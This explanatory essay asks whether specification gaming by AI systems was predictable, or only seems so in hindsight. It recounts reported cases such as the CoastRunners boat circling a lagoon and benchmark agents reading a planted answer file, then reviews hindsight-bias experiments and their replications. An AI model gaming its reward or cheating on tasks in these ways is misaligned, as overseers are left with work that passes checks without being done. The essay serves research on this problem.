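# Hindsight bias in judging whether AI specification gaming was predictable

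## Specification gaming and what it means to call it predictable

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, is behaviour by an AI system that satisfies the stated objective without achieving what the designer intended. It has occurred in simulated robots, video games and language models that write software. People who hear of a case often conclude that the designers should have seen it coming. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened, is a reason to distrust that conclusion. How much distrust it deserves depends partly on how gaming arises and partly on what a person means by "predictable", which can mean several different things.

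### How a system games its objective

Many AI systems learn by reinforcement learning. The system in training (the agent) acts, receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts shifts towards whatever behaviour earns the most reward. The reward function is the rule, usually written in code, that turns what happened into that number. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that earns reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it. For a language model that writes computer programs, the reward function might count how many automatic tests each program passes.

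The training environment is everything the agent acts in and on: a simulated kitchen, a video game, or the files and tools that a language model can reach. "Designer" here means whoever wrote the objective or built that environment. Designers can make mistakes in either, so *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) treats the reward function and the environment as parts of one task specification. The paper describes exploits, meaning particular unintended strategies, that arose from each kind of mistake. In one, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but the reward function depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised that face, and left the blue block alone. In another, a simulated robot that should have learned to walk used a bug in the simulator to hook its legs together and slide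 along the ground.

Specification gaming can happen even when the learning algorithm works correctly. Training optimises the reward that the designer implemented, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it, and the designer's intention affects training only through that reward. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a stronger algorithm may find an intricate solution that a weaker one would have missed, so a slightly faulty specification can work for years and then fail when the algorithm improves. A designer's past experience with a reward function is therefore an unreliable guide to what the next agent will do with it.

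### The boat race

The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. Their team was training agents on video games, including the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people think the goal of the game is to finish the course quickly and, preferably, ahead of the other boats. But players score by hitting targets along the route and get no points directly for progress round the course. The team assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, so it included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

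The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its laps to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, it scored about 20 percent higher, on average, than human players, and higher than it could have scored by completing the course normally.

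The team's assumption was reasonable. OpenAI noted that the vast majority of people would try to complete the course, so in ordinary human play a good score and a good race presumably go together. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) bases its definition on this sort of break between familiar and unfamiliar behaviour. The designer picks a stand-in for the true objective that seems reasonable for the behaviour they have in mind, but pursuing it outside that range makes performance on the true objective worse. The agent's circling in a lagoon was well outside the range.

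Krakovna and colleagues later explained the episode as an error in reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for steps along the way as well as for the final result. Shaping can change which behaviour is best unless the extra rewards are "potential-based". Roughly, the agent must gain reward for reaching a better position and lose the same amount for leaving it, so that a closed loop adds nothing. Targets that reappear instead give a reward on every lap. This explanation is mathematically correct, but it makes the episode sound more like a textbook mistake than it was. By OpenAI's account, the team used the score that came with the game and assumed it would do, rather than designing a shaping reward.

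The two authors called the behaviour "unexpected", but in the same post they referred readers to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an earlier paper that Amodei co-wrote, for a longer discussion of the general issue. So at least one of the people surprised by the boat had already published a warning about failures of that type.

### Gaming in current models

Current AI agents still game specifications, as the simple game-playing agents of 2016 did. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine current agents on tasks in ten categories, most of them with a planted opportunity to cheat. In one task, the agent had to work out from visual clues where a photograph was taken, but the image's metadata pointed to a file containing the coordinates. The benchmark counted it as cheating if the agent tried to read or use the file, but not if it only noticed the metadata. Overall cheating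 rates ranged from 11.2 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 percent for Grok 4.7.

Some newer models cheat much less on other tests. In November 2026 results from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent, across 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. These scenarios differ from CheatBench's, so the two sets of figures don't establish a trend.

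Training seems to be part of the cause. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models, each pair being one model before and after a round of reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning. In every pair, the later model gamed its specifications more often, by 32 to 170 percent. A person who knows this can reasonably expect more gaming from more such training, but can't tell from it which exploit will appear.

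### Three claims in one word

Someone who says that the lagoon was predictable might be claiming any of the following:

- Somebody recorded the prediction. There is a dated, unaltered statement, made before the result, that the agent would do this.
- A competent person with the information of the time would have given it a substantial probability.
- It looks obvious now.

Recorded predictions have the advantage that anyone can look them up, but they prove less than people tend to suppose. A writer who issues fifty warnings will probably get a few right, so judging the correct ones requires seeing the wrong ones too. The absence of a record also proves little, because most expectations are never written down. A designer who spots an exploit in time, for example, may fix it without recording it.

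The claim about a competent person concerns a foresight judgment, which is a probability given by someone who does not know the outcome. The claim can be true even if nobody recorded such a judgment, but it is vague until one specifies who counts as competent, what they knew, and how high a probability counts as substantial. A person who knew only the scoring rules of CoastRunners could have suspected that the score might reward something other than racing. To predict that the agent would circle in the lagoon, they would also have needed to know that three targets lay close enough together to hit in one circle, that the targets reappeared at a pace a boat could match, and that the points from the targets outweighed any loss from fires and crashes. They would also have had to guess that the learning algorithm would find the place at all. The probability threshold matters too, because a 10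 percent chance might well justify an afternoon of checking, but a person who gave that figure would still have expected the agent to do something else.

Sometimes the designer never gave the exploit any probability at all. Krakovna and colleagues suspect that the false assumptions behind gaming are mostly unspoken, details that "simply never occurred to the designer". Calling such an exploit foreseeable means claiming that some other competent person would have thought to ask whether it could happen. That may be true, but it needs its own evidence.

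Someone who says "It looks obvious now" about a case of specification gaming already knows what happened. Laidlaw opened a talk with the boat race and remarked that, with reward hacking, you "kind of know it when you see it". That is surely right about recognition, since anyone who sees a boat going round in circles can tell that something has gone wrong. But they see this only after the training run, so recognizing the problem doesn't show that they could have predicted it.

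So only the recorded prediction and the competent person's probability concern foresight. People very often treat present obviousness as evidence for the competent person's probability, reasoning that because the cause of the failure is plain now, anyone competent could have seen it beforehand. If a short argument leads from facts available in 2016 to the lagoon, that is some reason to think a person could have made the argument then. But whoever makes it today got the facts from the story, which includes the three targets, their timing and the lagoon because those turned out to matter, and leaves out nearly everything else about the game. The designers had the whole game in front of them and didn't know which details would matter. Hindsight bias, which psychologists have measured in many laboratory experiments, also tends to make people overestimate how predictable the failure was.

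### Naming the event before judging its probability

There is a further source of confusion, and it would remain even if nobody suffered from hindsight bias. Suppose that an environment contains 20 possible exploits, that they are independent of one another, and that each has a 3 percent chance of appearing in training. The chance that none appears is 0.97 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 54 percent. So the chance of at least one exploit is

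1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.46

Now suppose that exploit number 14 appears and the designers publish an account of it. Whether this was predictable depends on how the event is defined. The probability that the agent would game its objective somehow was 46 percent, but the probability that it would use exploit number 14 was 3 percent. Even someone who was certain that some exploit would appear should have given number 14 only about a 7 percent chance (3 divided by 46). A reader who has heard only about number 14 can easily mistake the 46 percent for the probability of that particular exploit.

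Treating the exploits as independent is a simplification. If all 20 rested on a single weakness, so that they appeared together or not at all, the chance of seeing at least one would drop to 3 percent. If each ruled out the others, it would rise to 60 percent. Real dependence can be strong, at least between agents that see one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that in networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Whatever the dependence, the chance of seeing at least one exploit is no lower than the chance of seeing any particular one on the list, and it is usually much higher.

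Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could instruct models to avoid the exact exploit in each setting because they had built the settings themselves. They add that designers of real deployments would probably not know every possible exploit and so could not write such precise instructions. A designer can therefore be right to expect an exploit without being able to say which one. That expectation is enough reason to watch for odd behaviour and keep the agent away from anything important, but closing an exploit before training starts requires knowing what it is.

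Measured rates vary just as much with the choice of event. In the tests by Phan and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra had an overall cheating rate of 47 percent, but it cheated in every run of the tedious-computation tasks and in none of the runs of a drawing competition. Asking whether a model will cheat is therefore not useful without specifying the task and the form of cheating. Phan and colleagues also warn that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they had planted.

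The outcome of the boat race can be described in at least three ways. The broadest is that some agent learning from some game's score will do something its designers did not intend. A narrower description is that an agent learning from the CoastRunners score will score well without finishing the race. Narrower still is that it will circle in the lagoon and hit the same three targets. Each description is a special case of the one before, so it cannot be more probable. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is good evidence that people foresaw the broadest event, but citing it as proof that they could have foreseen the circling in the lagoon confuses two different events.

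The remaining question is how much knowing about an exploit inflates the belief that people foresaw it, or could have. If competent people could have foreseen most exploits, more careful review before training would prevent most of them. But if most exploits only look foreseeable afterwards, reviewers will keep missing them, and it would be better to work on detection. Researchers have measured this shift in experiments that compare people who learn an outcome with people who do not, using everyday events, solved problems and legal cases. Philosophers have asked how much of the shift is a mistake, since an outcome is also evidence about how probable it was. Evidence closer to AI includes researchers' accounts of what surprised them and predictions that people recorded before a result came in. The most direct test would be to list possible exploits before a training run, collect probabilities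 from people who cannot know the result, and compare these with the estimates of people who do.

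## Laboratory experiments on knowing the outcome

Baruch Fischhoff began the experimental study of hindsight bias with *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), which was part of his doctoral dissertation. One influence on it, he recalls in *Judgment and Decision Making*, was Roberta Wohlstetter's history of the attack on Pearl Harbor, which showed how people came to blame the naval commander for missing signals that were buried in noise before the attack. Researchers can't measure the bias with a historical case like that, because they can't rerun the events for an audience that doesn't know the ending. Fischhoff therefore gave several groups of people the same description of a case, told each group a different ending, and asked all of them how probable each ending had been.

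### The first experiment

In Experiment 1, participants read a passage of about 150 words on a real but unfamiliar case. One case was the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkas of Nepal. Readers learned, among other things, that there were only about 12,000 Gurkas, that they were brave fighters on terrain that suited their raids, and that the older British commanders were used to fighting on plains. The other cases were a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and the treatment of two psychotherapy patients, Mrs Dewar and George.

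Fischhoff wrote four possible endings for each case and randomly divided the participants into five groups. One group read only the passage, so its members were outcome-blind judges, meaning people who assess a case using only the information available beforehand. The other four groups read the same passage plus a final sentence that presented one of the four endings as true. Only one ending had occurred, so three of these groups received a false report. All participants then estimated how probable each ending had been, given the passage, using percentages that added up to 100.

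For the English-speaking students who read about the war, the average estimates came out like this:

| Ending | No ending in the passage | This ending in the passage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| British victory (what really happened) | 33.8% | 57.2% | 23.4 points |
| Gurka victory | 21.3% | 38.4% | 17.1 points |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% | 15.7 points |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% | 14.7 points |

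Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, using two sets of students for the war and two for the riot, which gave 24 comparisons like those in the table. In all 24, reporting an ending raised the probability that participants gave it. The gains averaged 10.8 percentage points and ranged from 3.6 to 23.4, so the British victory, which had the largest gain, is not typical. Fischhoff used the term "creeping determinism" for this tendency to see a reported outcome as having been relatively inevitable. The inevitability was only relative, since most participants who were told an ending still thought things could have gone otherwise, and only 2.1 percent of them gave it a probability of 100 percent.

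The false reports are important to the design because they test whether knowing the ending merely helps readers notice real clues in the passage. Reporting a Gurka victory, which never happened, still raised its judged probability by 17 points with the same 150-word passage, so noticing real clues is unlikely to explain the effect. Something similar may well happen with specification gaming. Someone who finds an exploit predictable after reading about it might have found a quite different exploit just as predictable if they had read about that one instead.

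### Which facts seemed relevant

Participants also rated, on a seven-point scale, how relevant each fact in the passage had been to the outcome. One of the twelve facts in the passage on the war was that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Among the Hebrew-speaking students, the outcome-blind group gave this fact an average rating of 4.28, compared with 5.78 from students who believed that the British had won and 4.11 from those who believed that the Gurkas had won. A British victory makes the officers' new caution look like the turning point, while a defeat suggests that they learned it too late to matter.

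A reader who knows that the British won sees a clue in the passage that should have pointed to their victory. Readers who don't know the outcome see the same fact but have no particular reason to pick it out from the other eleven.

Other changes make less sense. The outcome-blind group gave its highest rating, 6.00, to the Gurkas' small numbers. Students who believed the British had won rated that fact only 4.44, although one would expect a British victory to make it seem more important. Each group had about 16 students, so some of these differences are probably noise. Fischhoff's statistical test supports only the conclusion that a fact's apparent relevance depends on the outcome people have in mind. It doesn't show that people always give more weight to the facts that best explain that outcome.

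Later work suggests that people's thoughts tend to fit the outcome they have learned. *Hindsight Bias*, a review by Roese and Vohs (2012), describes an experiment in which Louie (2005) collected people's spontaneous thoughts about a company's stock. Whether people had learned that the stock rose or fell, their thoughts were disproportionately consistent with that result.

Fischhoff gave all his groups the same twelve facts, but accounts of specification gaming, such as those of the boat race, mostly keep the details that turned out to matter. The experiments don't measure the effect of this selection, which probably makes the exploit look even more predictable than knowing the outcome alone would.

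### Trying to ignore the outcome

A participant in Experiment 1 could defend the higher number. Participants judged how probable the ending had been, and a person might reasonably treat the fact that it happened as some evidence about that. How far this defence works is a philosophical question with its own literature. Experiments 2 and 3 largely avoid the problem because participants had to say how someone who didn't know the outcome would answer. The actual answers of people who didn't know it are a good benchmark for those responses.

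In Experiment 2, Fischhoff gave 80 students passages that included an ending and told them to answer as they would have "had you not known what happened". They could not do this well. In 13 of 16 comparisons, they assigned the reported ending a higher average probability than the outcome-blind group did, and the gap averaged 9.2 points. The gap in Experiment 1 was 10.8 points, but the difference between the experiments was not statistically significant. The reported ending also affected the students' relevance ratings. Those trying to ignore a British victory thought they would have seen the importance of the officers' caution anyway.

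The size of the gap varied a lot between cases. It was 13 to 14 points for the two therapy patients but only about one point for the war. The estimate for a British victory rose only from 29.4 to 29.8 percent. Fischhoff could see no reason for the weak result other than sampling error, which is plausible with 15 to 20 people in a group. Still, this case had produced the largest shift in Experiment 1, so it would be unwise to rely on the figures for any single case.

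In Experiment 3, Fischhoff told 94 students that students elsewhere had read the same passages without learning the outcome, and asked them to guess those students' answers. Only some of the 94 had passages that included an outcome. Those whose passages did not include one guessed well, and their average guesses were within about 3.5 points, on average, of the real answers from Experiment 1. Those who were given an outcome attributed too much foresight to the other students. Their guesses for that outcome were higher than the guesses of students given no outcome in 14 of 16 comparisons, by 8.7 points on average.

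Of the three experiments, this one is closest to what people do when they judge the designers of an AI system. A reader who thinks OpenAI's team should have expected the boat to circle in the lagoon is estimating what other people would have thought without knowing the outcome. Fischhoff's students had an easier version of this task, because they were guessing about people much like themselves who had read the same page and been given a list of possible outcomes.

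Fischhoff considered several explanations. People may take in the outcome at once and reinterpret everything else they know to fit it. They may reason backwards from the outcome to the situation before it, which hides the other ways things could have gone, much as solving a maze from the exit hides the wrong turns. Or they may start from a probability of 100 percent and not adjust downwards far enough. He preferred the first explanation because it accounts best for the failures in Experiments 2 and 3. If making sense of the past is effortless, people may not notice that the outcome has changed their view, and so can't correct for it. But his experiments weren't designed to separate the three explanations, and more than one may be at work. Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007), in a journal editorial also titled *Hindsight Bias*, concluded that no single theory could explain all the known forms of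 the effect.

### The shift expressed as odds

Fischhoff also measured the effect in odds, because a rise of ten percentage points is a larger change for an event that started at 5 percent than for one that started at 45. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 33.8 percent gives odds of 0.338 / 0.662, or about 0.51, and 57.2 percent gives odds of about 1.34. The report of a British victory multiplied the estimated odds of that outcome by 1.34 / 0.51, or roughly 2.6.

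Over all 24 comparisons, the multiplier averaged 1.96 and ranged from 1.2 to 3.5. Reporting an outcome therefore roughly doubled its perceived odds, though Fischhoff described this as approximately doubling its perceived likelihood. With a multiplier of 1.96, an ending that started at 44 percent would rise to about 61 percent, whereas doubling its probability would give 88 percent.

The odds multiplier tended to be larger for endings that had seemed unlikely. The highest, 3.5, matches an ending of the Atlanta case that went from 11.2 to 30.6 percent. The relationship is loose, though. One ending in George's case rose from only 6.3 to 12.3 percent, a multiplier of about 2.1.

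If *p* is the foresight judgment and *m* is the multiplier, the hindsight judgment is

*mp* / (1 − *p* + *mp*)

Suppose judges who don't know the outcome would give an exploit a 10 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 9 (0.111). Multiplying those odds by 1.96 gives 0.218, a probability of about 18 percent. Multiplying them by 3.5 gives 0.389, or about 28 percent. So a reader who has heard about the exploit might think it had a chance of about 18 to 28 percent, when people at the time would have said 10 percent.

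This only illustrates the size of the effect. The multipliers come from students who read about a war, a riot and two patients, and none of them judged an AI system. The multipliers are also ratios between group averages, so they don't describe how far any one person's estimate would move.

The calculation doesn't work for an exploit that never occurred to the designer, because multiplying zero can't produce 28 percent. Even Fischhoff's participants who weren't told the outcome saw a list of all four possible endings, and designers have no such list. Someone who reads about the exploit learns both that it was possible and that it happened. Experiments with a fixed list of endings measure only the effect of learning which one happened.

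### Comparing people with their own earlier predictions

All three of Fischhoff's experiments compare different groups. In the version that Roese and Vohs call the hypothetical design, people who know the outcome answer as if they didn't. This design is convenient because nobody has to make a prediction before the event. But it yields only a difference between averages, so it can't show that any particular person's view has changed.

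The main alternative is the memory design, in which people make a prediction before the event and try to recall it afterwards. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth used it in 1972, when President Nixon was about to visit China and the Soviet Union. They asked people how probable various events were, such as Nixon meeting Chairman Mao or visiting Lenin's tomb. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their original estimates and to say which events they believed had happened.

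People remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. Fischhoff also describes how this reduced their sense of having been surprised. Too many of the events they had originally called extremely unlikely or impossible went on to happen, but their remembered predictions included almost no such events.

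Later researchers found similar distortions with plain facts. Blank and colleagues mention a study in which people learned that the Eiffel Tower is 300 metres high and then remembered their earlier guesses as closer to 300 metres than they had been.

The memory design gives each person their own baseline, but someone who remembers the number they wrote down will show no bias, however obvious the event now seems to them. A small effect may therefore mean only that people have good memories.

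The two designs correspond to different people who judge specification gaming. Someone reading about an exploit for the first time is like the people in Fischhoff's groups, who had no earlier judgment to recall. A researcher who worked on the system, and who says afterwards that the team had half expected trouble, is like the people who made predictions about Nixon. The researcher may be sincere and still be wrong, since Fischhoff and Beyth's participants were trying to remember correctly. It is hard to know how much weight to give the researcher's memory unless there is a recorded prediction to check it against.

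### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

Roese and Vohs argue that "hindsight bias" covers three things, which they treat as levels stacked on one another:

- Memory distortion is misremembering one's own earlier judgment ("I said it would happen"). Researchers measure it by comparing what people recall with what they recorded.
- Inevitability is a belief about the world ("It had to happen"). Researchers ask people how far they agree with statements such as that no different outcome was possible under the circumstances.
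- Foreseeability is a belief about one's own knowledge ("I knew it would happen"). Researchers ask for ratings of how easily one could have predicted the event.

In this scheme, each level includes the one below and adds something. Believing that one foresaw an event suggests that the event was bound to happen. Whatever strengthens the sense of foreseeability therefore tends to strengthen the sense of inevitability, but not the other way round. Roese and Vohs cite experiments in which different factors affected different levels, but they call the evidence for this arrangement sparse.

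Newer evidence makes it hard to treat memory, foreseeability and inevitability as a single quantity. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* reports a study that measured all three in the same people. After they learned the outcome, their memories of what they had expected moved towards it, as usual, but their ratings of foreseeability and inevitability fell by 12.6 and 8.5 points, the reverse of hindsight bias. If the study had used only one of the three measures, it could have found either hindsight bias or the reverse, depending on the measure.

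The distinction between inevitability and foreseeability is especially useful for specification gaming. The simulated robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground was exploiting a bug in the simulator. Given that bug and a learning algorithm good enough to find it, something like this may have been close to inevitable. It doesn't follow that anyone could have foreseen it, because nobody may have known about the bug. A reader can be right that the system "had to" find the exploit but wrong to conclude that the designers ought to have known. Readers are tempted to draw that conclusion because they learn the explanation along with the outcome, and the explanation strongly supports the claim that the behaviour was inevitable.

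Researchers testing whether people overestimate how predictable gaming was need to word the question carefully. The same person could give different answers to "How likely was this, given how the system worked?" and "How likely would the designers have thought this was?", and only the second question is about foresight.

### Attempts to repeat the experiments

Fischhoff's groups were small, and psychologists have since failed to reproduce many classic findings. The FORRT replication atlas, an online record of attempts to repeat published studies, lists one success and two failures for Fischhoff (1975).

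In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) reported a successful replication of Experiment 2, in which people try to answer as if they didn't know the outcome. They call it a very close replication. It had 890 participants, compared with Fischhoff's 80, and the average effect was *d* = 0.60. *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.60 puts the average person who knows the outcome above about 73 percent of the people who don't. That is close to Fischhoff's result in Experiment 1, where slightly over 70 percent of the participants who were given an ending rated it above the average rating from those who weren't. Chen and colleagues also repeated an experiment from Slovic and Fischhoff's *On the psychology of experimental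 surprises* (1977) with 608 people, and found an average *d* of 0.40.

One of the failed replications is by Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), who preregistered their study, meaning they committed to a plan before collecting the data. They repeated Fischhoff's Experiment 2 with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between judgments made with and without knowledge of the outcome. When they pooled all the comparisons, in an analysis they describe as exploratory, the effect was only *d* = 0.12. They conclude that Fischhoff's experiment has low replicability.

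The other failure on the list, Pinto (2024), may not be a separate study. The sentence the atlas quotes from it matches one in Seda and colleagues' summary almost word for word, and both projects studied depressive symptoms as well as hindsight bias. If they are the same project, the count is one success and one failure.

The Brazilian sample was smaller than Chen and colleagues', but probably not small enough to explain the difference in results. If the 431 people were divided evenly among an outcome-blind group and four groups with different endings, each group had about 86 people. At the usual 5 percent significance level, a comparison of two such groups would detect a true effect of 0.60 about 97 percent of the time, but an effect of 0.39 only about 72 percent of the time. Some comparisons could therefore have missed a weaker bias, though it is less likely that all of them did.

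The pooled estimate of 0.12 is close to the bottom of its reported 95 percent confidence interval, 0.07 to 0.37, although an interval of this kind normally has the estimate near its middle. One of the numbers may be a misprint, perhaps with a missing minus sign. If the lower limit should be −0.07, the interval includes zero, which the printed interval does not. In either case, the upper limit is well below the 0.60 that Chen and colleagues found, so the two studies' results conflict.

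The reason they disagree is unclear. Both teams tried to follow the original closely, and both repeated the same one of Fischhoff's three experiments. A difference in language probably doesn't explain the disagreement by itself, because Fischhoff got similar patterns from English-speaking and Hebrew-speaking students. The choice of case might matter more, because in Fischhoff's Experiment 2 the effect was large for the therapy cases but almost vanished for the war.

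### The average size of the effect

Two replications are limited evidence when the wider literature contains hundreds of results. Meta-analyses, which statistically combine many studies, find a real but fairly small bias on average.

In *The hindsight bias*, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) combined 122 studies and found an overall correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and the judgment people gave. With groups of equal size, this corresponds to a *d* of about 0.35. In *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004) combined 252 effect sizes from 95 studies and found an average *d* of 0.39 (confidence interval 0.36 to 0.42). An effect that size would put the average person who knows the outcome above about 65 percent of those who don't.

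The two estimates agree well, but they aren't fully independent, since the later analysis presumably drew on many of the same experiments. Most of the studies were published (83 of the 95 in the later analysis), and journals tend to prefer positive results, so the true average may be somewhat lower. However, it would have to be much lower to match Seda and colleagues' 0.12.

Guilbault and colleagues also found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the height of a tower, than for real events and case histories. Neutral outcomes produced larger effects than good or bad ones. A published account of specification gaming is a case history, usually with an unwelcome outcome, so both findings suggest a below-average effect. But readers of such accounts get facts selected with the ending in mind and no list of alternatives, and both of these probably increase the effect. A general average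 cannot show which influence is stronger.

A small average effect can still change decisions. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham estimated that the share of people who might decide differently because of hindsight bias ranges from zero in some conditions to a maximum of between 7 and 27 percent. The share varies because the bias changes a decision only when it pushes an estimate past a threshold. Suppose a review panel blames designers for any exploit that had at least a 15 percent chance beforehand. With Fischhoff's average multiplier, the bias would raise an estimate of 2 percent to 4, and the panel would still excuse the designers. It would raise an estimate of 30 percent to 46, and the panel would blame them either way. But it would raise an estimate of 10 percent to 18, and the panel would blame designers it would otherwise have excused.

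Telling the panel about hindsight bias would probably not help. In Guilbault and colleagues' analysis, studies that tried to reduce the bias did not have smaller effects than the others. Fischhoff writes in his retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), that warnings have no discernible effect, though helping people reconstruct their earlier point of view might. Roese and Vohs are more hopeful about having people think of other causal explanations for what happened. Blank and colleagues say that such methods sometimes work, but that a sizeable reduction usually takes great effort.

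## Experiments on solved problems, research findings and legal judgments

Fischhoff's readers chose from four possible endings to the war in Nepal, and most people could have thought of all four. Like the answer to a riddle, an exploit may not occur to anyone beforehand, but anyone can check it once they have heard it. Experiments with puzzles, research results, inventions and accidents are closer to that situation than Fischhoff's experiment is.

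### Surprise and explanation

Surprise might protect people from hindsight bias, since anyone astonished to hear about the boat in the lagoon has good evidence that they hadn't expected it. *Hindsight Bias in Insight and Mathematical Problem Solving* (Ash and Wiley, 2008) describes a version of the insufficient-adjustment theory in which people adjust further from the known outcome if they remember being surprised by it. If that version is right, a very strange exploit should cause little bias.

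The sense-making account instead predicts that the effect of surprise depends on whether people can explain the outcome. Surprised people look for a cause. If they find a good one, the outcome starts to look like a natural result of facts that were there all along, and the bias grows. If they find none, they stay surprised and may decide that nobody could have known, which shrinks or reverses the bias. Roese and Vohs, citing work by Pezzo and others, conclude that surprising outcomes can increase hindsight bias, but only when people reach a coherent explanation. They add that a better explanation produces a larger bias.

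A reward loophole fits this process very well. The boat went round in circles because hitting targets earned points and the targets kept coming back. That explanation takes one sentence and starts from scoring rules that existed before training. The behaviour seems bizarre at first, then makes complete sense. If an agent instead drove its boat backwards and nobody could work out why, readers would probably stay puzzled, and few would blame the designers for failing to predict it.

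A correct explanation can still mislead. Roese and Vohs cite an argument by Dawes (1993) that people can see how many causes might lead to many different futures, but look back on the past as if one or a few causes led to the outcome they know about. The scoring rule in CoastRunners was also compatible with a loop elsewhere on the course, or with an agent that raced normally and never found a loop.

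Being told why something happened seems to add to the effect of learning that it happened. *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Wong (1995) in which people read about 12 studies of teaching methods. For each study they read either the real result or its opposite, with or without an explanation, and the explanations made the results seem more obvious. It also describes work by Maguire and colleagues (2011) on surprising events, such as a person oversleeping on the day of an important meeting. People given an explanation, such as a power cut that stopped the alarm, were less surprised than people who had to think of one themselves. Readers of a published exploit usually receive an explanation too.

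Designers may err in the opposite direction from readers. Roese and Vohs suggest that after a bad outcome, people who felt in control tend to say they could never have seen it coming, while bystanders tend to say they knew it would happen. This isn't settled, since they offer it partly to reconcile studies with conflicting results. If it is right, a designer's claim that nobody could have known also deserves some suspicion.

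### Puzzles before and after the answer

Ash and Wiley tested how people remember a puzzle's difficulty after trying it. They gave 51 psychology students four multistep maths problems and four insight problems, which tempt people to think about them in the wrong way. One insight problem starts with three full glasses and three empty ones in a row, and the solver must make full and empty glasses alternate while moving only one glass. The answer is to pick up the second glass, pour its contents into the fifth and put it back, but people naturally think about rearranging the row.

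Before trying the problems, the students marked on a 7.3-centimetre line how likely they were to solve each one in three minutes. They then tried the problems, and the experimenter spent about a minute explaining each solution. A week later, the students tried to reproduce their original marks. Ash and Wiley repeated the procedure with 48 other students but never showed them the solutions.

The table gives the average change from the original mark to the remembered one, in centimetres. A positive number means students remembered being more confident than they were.

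| Problem and result | Solution shown | Solution not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, solved | +0.82 | +1.07 |
| Maths, not solved | +0.36 | +0.19 |
| Insight, solved | +0.70 | +0.56 |
| Insight, not solved | +0.66 | −0.60 |

Six of the eight changes were statistically significant; the exceptions were the two for unsolved maths problems. The bottom row, for unsolved insight problems, matters most for exploits. Students who saw the answer after failing to solve an insight problem for three minutes later remembered having been more confident than they were, while those who never saw it remembered having been less confident. The gap between the two groups is 1.26 centimetres, or about 17 percent of the line.

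That comparison is between two experiments with different students, so it is weaker than one between randomly assigned groups. The samples were also small, with 25 people in the first experiment and 30 in the second, because Ash and Wiley analysed only students who had solved at least one problem of each kind and failed at least one of each. They thought false positives were unlikely because earlier studies had found hindsight bias so reliably. This reason is weaker now that Seda and colleagues have failed to reproduce one of the best-known of those studies.

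The students had also rated how important each part of a problem would be for solving it. Those who solved an insight problem later remembered these ratings as more accurate than they had been, but those who failed and then saw the solution did not. So people who are shown a solution can remember their chances of finding it as better than they had thought, yet remember fairly accurately which details had seemed important. This may not help readers of exploit stories, who have no earlier ratings to remember. Fischhoff's readers had none either, and their view of which facts mattered changed with the outcome.

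Seeing an answer can also make a problem look harder. Ash and Wiley describe an experiment by Hoch and Loewenstein (1989) in which participants tried two insight problems and two problems that people solve step by step. They then estimated what percentage of their peers would solve each problem, half of them after seeing the solutions. Those who had seen the solutions gave higher estimates for the insight problems but lower ones for the step-by-step problems.

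Ash and Wiley call this pattern an artefact because Hoch and Loewenstein grouped people who had solved a problem with people who had failed. That label seems too strong. If people were randomly assigned to see the solutions, both groups should have contained similar numbers of successful solvers, so the difference between them still measures the average effect of seeing the answer. Whether that effect was an error depends on how many peers could solve each problem. A full solution may reveal work that people had overlooked, in which case a lower estimate could be more accurate.

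Many exploits resemble insight problems, since the trick takes one sentence to state. An exploit that depends on a long chain of steps through a simulator's code might look harder once explained, but perhaps only to people who have tried the problem. In *I Knew-It-All-Along, Just Not on My Own*, one group of students worked through the steps of a statistical test, while another saw the correct answers without doing the work. The second group thought the steps were easier and gave themselves a better chance of getting them right. Hom and Ciaramitaro's *GTIDHNIHS* found that people judging anagrams in hindsight underestimated their difficulty compared with people who had worked on them. Neither comparison separates the effect of seeing an answer from the effect of skipping the work, but someone who reads about an exploit also sees the answer without doing the work.

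### Finding a loophole and recognising one

Only 5 of the 25 students in Ash and Wiley's first analysis solved the hardest insight problem, yet the experimenter could explain any of the solutions in about a minute. Exploits are probably also much harder to find than to recognise. Suppose, as a simplified example, that an environment allows 1,000 strategies, five of which are exploits, and that a designer has time to examine 50 strategies chosen at random. The designer has a 5 percent chance of finding any particular exploit and about a 23 percent chance of finding at least one of the five. A reader who has heard about an exploit needs to examine only that one strategy.

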